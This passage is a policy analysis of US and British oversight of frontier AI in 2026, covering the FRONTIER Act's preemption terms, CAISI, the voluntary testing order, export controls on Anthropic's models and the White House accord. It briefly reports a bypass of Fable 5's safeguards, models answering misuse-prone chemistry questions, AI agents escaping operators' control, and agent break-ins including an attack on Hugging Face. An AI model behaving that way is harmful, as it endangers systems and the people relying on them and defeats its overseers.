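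States would keep a role in enforcement. Under both the June draft and the July bill, a state attorney general could choose to receive developers' reports and to sue developers that break the federal rules. Trahan's office presented this as a safeguard in case the federal government did not enforce the law. It protects the existing rules well, but states could not use it to add rules that Congress had left out.

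### Building an agency before it is needed

Bullock's other argument for a federal law is that agencies take years to become competent. AI may create extremely serious national security risks within ten years, and possibly within two. If it does, the federal government will probably have to handle them, because it has much more money and expertise than any state and is responsible for national security. It cannot hire the staff it needs in a few months, so Bullock argues that it should start now. Even if the new agency did little at first, the law would give a more willing administration powers it could use in an emergency.

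This is one of the better arguments for accepting a narrow mandate. The law would be useful for what officials learn from running it, as well as for the duties it imposes immediately. The FDA's history offers some support, since experienced officials had proposals ready when disasters persuaded Congress to act. But gaining that experience depends on funding, and the July bill dropped the $100 million a year that would have paid for much of it.

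It also conflicts with preemption. Bullock points out that states have passed AI laws far more easily than Congress has. A federal law that stopped states from passing more could leave the rules of 2026 in place while the technology kept changing. The June draft's three-year limit reduced this danger, but the July summary lists no such limit. Floor preemption would remove most of the danger, because states could keep adding rules while the federal agency gained experience.

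### The industry's case for one rulebook

Matt Schruers, who leads the trade group CCIA, says the industry wants a consistent national standard rather than preemption for its own sake. He said at a debate on 1 December that conflicting rules are especially costly for small businesses and might lead some services to leave a state (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He gave the example of laws that require companies to check users' ages but restrict the personal information they can use to do it.

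CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. CCIA assumed this faster adoption rather than observing it, so the estimate is poor evidence of what the present conflicts cost.

Obeying fifty sets of rules is difficult, but the FRONTIER Act would barely affect Schruers's best example. The bill leaves laws on children's safety to the states, and small businesses do not train models with 10^26 operations. Only three main state laws cover frontier safety, and they share most of their definitions. The July bill would spare developers some duplicated paperwork, but it would benefit them more by preventing stricter laws later.

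Doug Fiefia, whose Utah bill the White House had opposed, spoke at the same debate. He would leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states and have Congress deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. The July bill divides the work similarly. But Fiefia objected to stopping state action for three years, calling that "a lifetime in AI". The three-year limit comes from the June draft, and he would have more reason to object to a bill with no expiry date. He plans to reintroduce his own bill.

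### What industry still gains from a floor

In the earlier bargaining model, the veto holder accepts a federal law with a breadth of up to 5 if it replaces differing state laws, but only up to 2 if it sets a minimum that states can exceed (floor preemption).

The July bill falls between these cases. Suppose, for illustration, that the three subjects it covers account for 2 of the 3 units she loses from differences between state laws. She would still lose the other unit after the bill passed. Her loss without a bill is 4, so she would accept a breadth of up to 4. Trahan's change to a floor would lower that limit from 4 to 2. On these numbers, Trahan gives up a good deal of bargaining power to keep the stricter state laws.

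This result holds even if industry expects more state laws. If the cost of the differences between state laws rose from 3 to 4, the veto holder would accept up to 6 for full replacement but still only 2 under a floor. New state laws make industry more eager for a federal bill only if that bill would remove them.

In practice, companies could gain from a floor in ways the simple model leaves out:

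- The emergency section would protect them from improvised restrictions like the export controls of June 2026.
- Developers that already follow the strictest state laws would see their competitors held to similar standards everywhere.
- Some state legislators might decide that a good federal law made their own bills unnecessary.

Each unit of benefit of this kind would raise the veto holder's limit by one, to 3, 4 or more. The protection from improvised orders is probably the most valuable, since no state law can provide it. But a floor would also create new uncertainty, because someone would have to decide whether a state law was "more protective" than the federal one. That is hard to decide if the state law requires stricter audits but allows slower incident reports. Companies and states could spend years arguing over this in court.

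Butler, of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, proposed a different way to get uniformity. Congress would match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts under ordinary rules. If the federal standard were high enough, states would have less reason to exceed it, and industry would get fairly consistent rules, though at the level of the strictest state.

### The election and the president's veto

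Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 in November 2026, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach a vote when the new Congress meets in January, so Trahan no longer needs to offer as much preemption to get a bill through the House. Her revision would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

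She would still need Republicans elsewhere. If every Democrat in the Senate supported a bill, it would need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and, if everyone votes, 290 members of the House, so it would require 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republican representatives. A bill written by one party is unlikely to get that many, so President Trump could block most versions with a veto.

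His position is not entirely clear. In March the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and he has dismissed calls to slow AI down as "negative forces". But his administration's use of export controls against Anthropic shows that it sometimes wants the power to stop a model. The FRONTIER Act would give that power a firm legal basis and assign it to a member of his cabinet, but it would also limit what the rest of his administration could do. He might accept this in return for preemption of state laws, but a federal floor that states could exceed would give him much less.

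Voters may have made a refusal politically riskier. In one exit poll, 56 percent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But the question combined AI with data centres, and many people who dislike a data centre near their home may have no opinion on licensed verifiers.

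The election also strengthened the states. Democrats took full control of six more state governments and won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, won a seat in the House of Representatives. He supports federal safety standards with independent verification, and he may have to vote on whether those standards should override SB 53.

### Rival committees and bills

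The House sent the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The June draft would probably have gone to several more committees, since it also dealt with fraud, schools and employment. Dropping those subjects therefore removed several committee chairs who might have blocked the bill, though it did nothing to satisfy the AI companies.

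One proposed solution is a special committee for AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, declined in October to rule one out. Lau and colleagues, citing Semafor, report that some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdictions. They have good reason to, because a chair who no longer oversaw AI would lose influence over one of the country's richest industries. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee of both chambers, but Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader over him on 1 December. Schumer has not taken a position on the idea.

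The competing bills would also give the work to different agencies, with the FRONTIER Act assigning it to the Department of Commerce and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill to the Department of Energy. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order shutdowns, while Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until Congress had created a new agency. The choice of agency partly determines which committees will oversee the regulator, so members who agree on the duties may disagree about who should enforce them. Lieu and the other leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI had already rejected the June draft as a basis for "productive dialogue".

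In November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act. Senator Mark Warner had used the same name in July for a separate plan to test and verify models. The House outline has support from both parties because Maloy is a Republican, while Trahan's revision may lose its bipartisan support. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the Republican leader in the Senate, John Thune, has also worked with Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar to draft a bill on catastrophic risk.

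The FRONTIER Act had eleven cosponsors by mid-November, but it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. With only a few weeks left, party leaders were concentrating on AI chip export limits, which they hoped to add to the annual defence bill.

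## Oversight of frontier AI without a new statute in the United States and Britain

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law, but the US government has tested frontier models with the companies' consent since 2024, and in June 2026 it used an export law to force two of these models off the market. Britain's government promised in 2024 to put the most powerful models under binding rules, but it still depends on the companies' consent.

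### The American testing centre

The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards but does not regulate companies. Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements with it in August 2024, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. President Biden had also ordered developers to test their models and report to the government, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, as Linklaters notes.

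In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". He kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made it the industry's main point of contact in government. It would evaluate "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and help resist foreign rules that burden American companies. CAISI therefore tests the companies and defends their interests abroad. It deals with one industry and needs its goodwill to do its work, which is close to the design that worried Jonathan Macey.

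MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presented the change as continuing the institute's core mission, while Carvao (2025) saw a shift in emphasis from safety to "secure innovation". Both descriptions are fair, since the testing continued but its stated purpose changed. Lutnick could make the change by announcement because no statute defined the centre's job.

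CAISI has expertise, but it cannot make a company submit a model, answer a question, fix a fault or delay a release. By May 2026 it led a testing task force with members from more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. It also helps develop tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes one made up of 600 chemistry questions that could serve good or bad purposes. Scale AI tried them on about thirty frontier models and found that the models usually answered even when they recognised the possible misuse.

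The administration renamed the centre again in the autumn of 2026, replacing "AI" with "Super Intelligence". An unsigned summary, Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, claims that the centre has stopped publishing its regular safety assessments. According to the summary, the department dismissed one director within days of an April appointment, the next resigned after a few months, and staff now report informally to the White House. The centre still publishes some guidance. In October it joined two security agencies in issuing ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that escape their operators' control (ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). But if the summary is right, a president can curtail the centre's publishing without asking Congress, and bills that would give it statutory powers would make that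 harder.

### The voluntary order of June 2026

After Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, some officials who had dismissed AI risk began to worry about the model's hacking ability. A few publicly compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press. A draft order in May would have given the government 90 days to review models submitted voluntarily. King & Spalding, citing Politico, report that the White House withdrew the draft after David Sacks, its former AI adviser, urged the president to reconsider. The version Trump signed on 2 June calls for a review period of about a month (Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026)).

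The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets up the following procedure:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
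4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

The order also provides that nothing in this procedure authorises a compulsory licence or permit, so from the start Trump ruled out the power that makes drug regulation effective. The government also gave up breadth, because the mandate would not cover a model that could help design a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

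Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each called the order an important step (Fortune, 2026). Senator Mark Warner also welcomed it, but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled" (Newsday).

On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was final, but it did not disclose the document, the tests or the starting date (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). It had still not published the framework in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Twenty-eight organisations, from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked for its release (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). They accepted that some details might have to stay secret, but warned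 that rules known only to the largest developers could entrench those developers and lead to capture. They also warned that Congress could hardly write a law on testing without seeing how the government already tested models. Secrecy also makes capture harder to detect, because outsiders cannot tell how strict the examiners are.

### Export controls on Fable 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, its most capable models. The requirement also covered foreign employees at its American offices. The company could not separate foreign users from Americans at such short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

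Lutnick said he was concerned that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models (Kim, 2026, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*). Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter contained no specifics and that officials had given it only verbal evidence. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which the method turned up a few minor, previously known software flaws, which it said other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control agency, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. The government has not published a finding, so outsiders cannot judge who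 was right.

The legal basis was thin. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department cited a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule against supplying foreign military intelligence. The law firm found several novelties:

- The department seems to have treated a model itself as controlled technology for the first time. An earlier rule had covered only the weights.
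- It treated remote use of a model as an export, although it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not one.
- A bill pending in Congress would give it power over remote access, which implies that it did not already have that power.
- The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country.

A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The customer's argument is much like the one that defeated the FDA over cigarettes, although judges often defer more to the government on national security.

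Anthropic had no hearing before it had to comply. Kessler also testified that no other department had reviewed the decision, because such a letter does not need the sign-off that a licence application does (S&P Global (2026)). Two weeks later Lutnick exempted Anthropic's own foreign staff and some trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5. On 1 July Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the controls on both models and that the company could offer Mythos 5 to American organisations (MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026)). S&P Global calls this a partial reversal.

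The Commerce Department used a letter to take a product used by hundreds of millions of people off the market in a single evening. No frontier AI law in force has produced anything as forceful. Even the EU's AI Office, which has the power to withdraw a model, has not used it.

The episode also changed what "voluntary" meant. On 26 June another developer said it had shown the government its next models and, at the government's request, would first release them only to a small group of partners. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew the agency had "tools at our disposal". Ropes & Gray (2026) had already suggested that the June order, though voluntary in form, might have mandatory implications, and Bullock described the export decision as a de facto licensing regime.

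The restriction is flawed as a threat because Anthropic had cooperated. The US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, then restricted the model anyway. Other companies may conclude that cooperation gives them little protection. Kessler also pointed to CAISI as the place where the department assesses models, so a developer that confidentially shows the centre a weakness now has to consider whether the next letter will be based on it.

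Anthropic argued that a statute should let the government block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process. The FRONTIER Act's hearings and written findings would meet part of that request.

### The incidents of 2026 and the White House accord

Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, noted that the White House finished its testing framework a few weeks after some of the summer's break-ins by AI agents. The break-ins probably did not prompt the framework, because the June order had already set a 60-day deadline, which expired at the beginning of August.

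The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, was more clearly a response to the incidents. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described it as making self-regulation Washington's answer. In the one-page accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI each promised to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of the whole system. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The government does not appoint the auditors or prescribe a method of testing (Business Standard's *US AI accord*). The heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple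 AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

The accord may produce audits sooner than any American statute. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for board committees to meet by 31 January 2027 (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). Illinois will not require audits until 2028, but it can penalise a company that skips one, while the accord has no penalties.

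The incidents increased demand for oversight but did not settle what form it should take. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the administration moved towards government scrutiny in June and then, apparently, towards "self-policing". The incidents may resemble the near-collapse of Long-Term Capital Management more than the Elixir deaths, because few members of the public suffered visible harm. Attitudes in Congress could still change. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats plan to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents, and that a group of business leaders wants mandatory incident reports and a power to halt models that pose catastrophic risks.

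### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

On 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry was already under way when OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

The FTC enforces laws against unfair or deceptive practices and unfair competition. These laws apply to most businesses, so the FTC does not have to define a frontier model. Unlike CAISI, it can also compel companies to hand over documents and testify. If a company advertised the audits it had promised under the accord and then never held them, the FTC could try to treat the promise as deceptive. The accord might then gain some of the force that SB 53 gives to published safety frameworks.

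But these powers are poorly suited to catastrophic risk. A company that describes a dangerous model honestly has not deceived anyone. To call a practice unfair, the commission must show that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits do not outweigh it. That is hard to show for a disaster that has never happened. The commission usually cannot fine a company for a first violation. President Trump dismissed its two Democratic members in March 2025, so the inquiry also depends on what his administration wants from it.

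### Britain's institute and its missing bill

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same month as the American one. At a summit at Bletchley Park that month, leading developers agreed that governments could test their models before release. The British government stressed that the institute was not a regulator. It has no legal right to see a model, and Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the companies had still not let it test models before release. The institute later carried out a joint pre-release test with its American counterpart, and in 2026 it helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and took bias and free speech out of its remit, four months before Lutnick made a similar change in Washington.

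The Labour Party had planned to replace voluntary oversight with law, and its 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After Labour won, the King's Speech of July 2024, which sets out the government's programme, repeated the aim in vaguer terms but did not list a bill. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would legislate within a year. The law would be very narrow, making the companies' voluntary commitments binding and the institute independent.

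The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had put off the bill, partly to stay in line with the new Trump administration. In June it reported that Kyle now planned a "comprehensive" bill covering copyright as well as safety, which would have to wait for the next session of Parliament. On 7 September 2026 the government published an update on its AI policy that listed no frontier AI bill. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a wide-ranging AI law and a single regulator.

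The narrow bill was already late when Kyle widened it, so widening did not cause the initial delay. The documented reasons for the delay, a wish to align with Washington and a fear that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies, had nothing to do with the bill's breadth. Widening probably lengthened the delay, because it tied safety testing to a bitter dispute between AI developers and the creative industries over the use of copyrighted work in training. The delay may also have led to the widening, because ministers needed a bill in which to settle copyright and this one was still unwritten.

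Labour had a majority of more than 170 seats in the House of Commons, so no committee chair or minority of legislators could have stopped a short bill on a handful of companies. The obstacle was the government's reluctance. This case fits poorly with the weak form of the claim about narrow mandates, because keeping the bill narrow did not help once the government no longer wanted to introduce it.

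### What voluntary access is worth

The table sets out what each arrangement provides.

| Arrangement | What the government obtains | What it cannot do | What could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements | Tests of models before release | Compel access or delay a release | A company or the Commerce Department |
| June 2026 order | Up to 30 days with models that are good at hacking | Require a licence | A later order, or companies that decline |
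| White House accord | Promises of controls and outside audits | Penalise a broken promise | Any signatory, for itself |
| Export controls on Fable 5 | Withdrawal of a model within hours | Set general safety duties | A court or the Commerce Department |
| FTC inquiry | Documents and testimony under compulsion | Act on danger alone | The commission |
| British institute | Tests of models before release | Compel access or delay a release | A company, or either government |

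Speed is the best argument for the voluntary arrangements. The White House designed its testing framework in two months, while Congress has debated frontier AI bills since 2024. Voluntary testing may also produce more candour, because engineers discussing a half-finished model are likely to be more careful with an agency that can fine their employer. Governments also gain some of the expertise that Bullock wants them to build early. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) point to the technical knowledge already concentrated in CAISI.

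These arrangements have lasted so far, although the usual objection to them is that they end when a company or a government changes its mind. The British institute outlasted a change of governing party in 2024, and the American centre outlasted one in 2025. No large developer seems to have publicly withdrawn. Governments have been more willing to change the purpose of the testing, and how much the public learns about it, than to stop it. Companies have had little reason to leave, because the tests have rarely disadvantaged them. The real trial would come if a tester found a serious danger in a model worth billions of dollars and its developer wanted to release it anyway. Neither institute could stop the release. The American government could try export controls again, though it might lose in court, and each use of them gives developers another reason to be less candid with the testers.

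Britain would have even fewer options, because most frontier developers are American. Lutnick's letter barred every foreign person from using Fable 5, and Anthropic mentioned no exception for allied governments. Under the letter's terms, the British officials who had helped test the model's safeguards could no longer use the model without an American licence.
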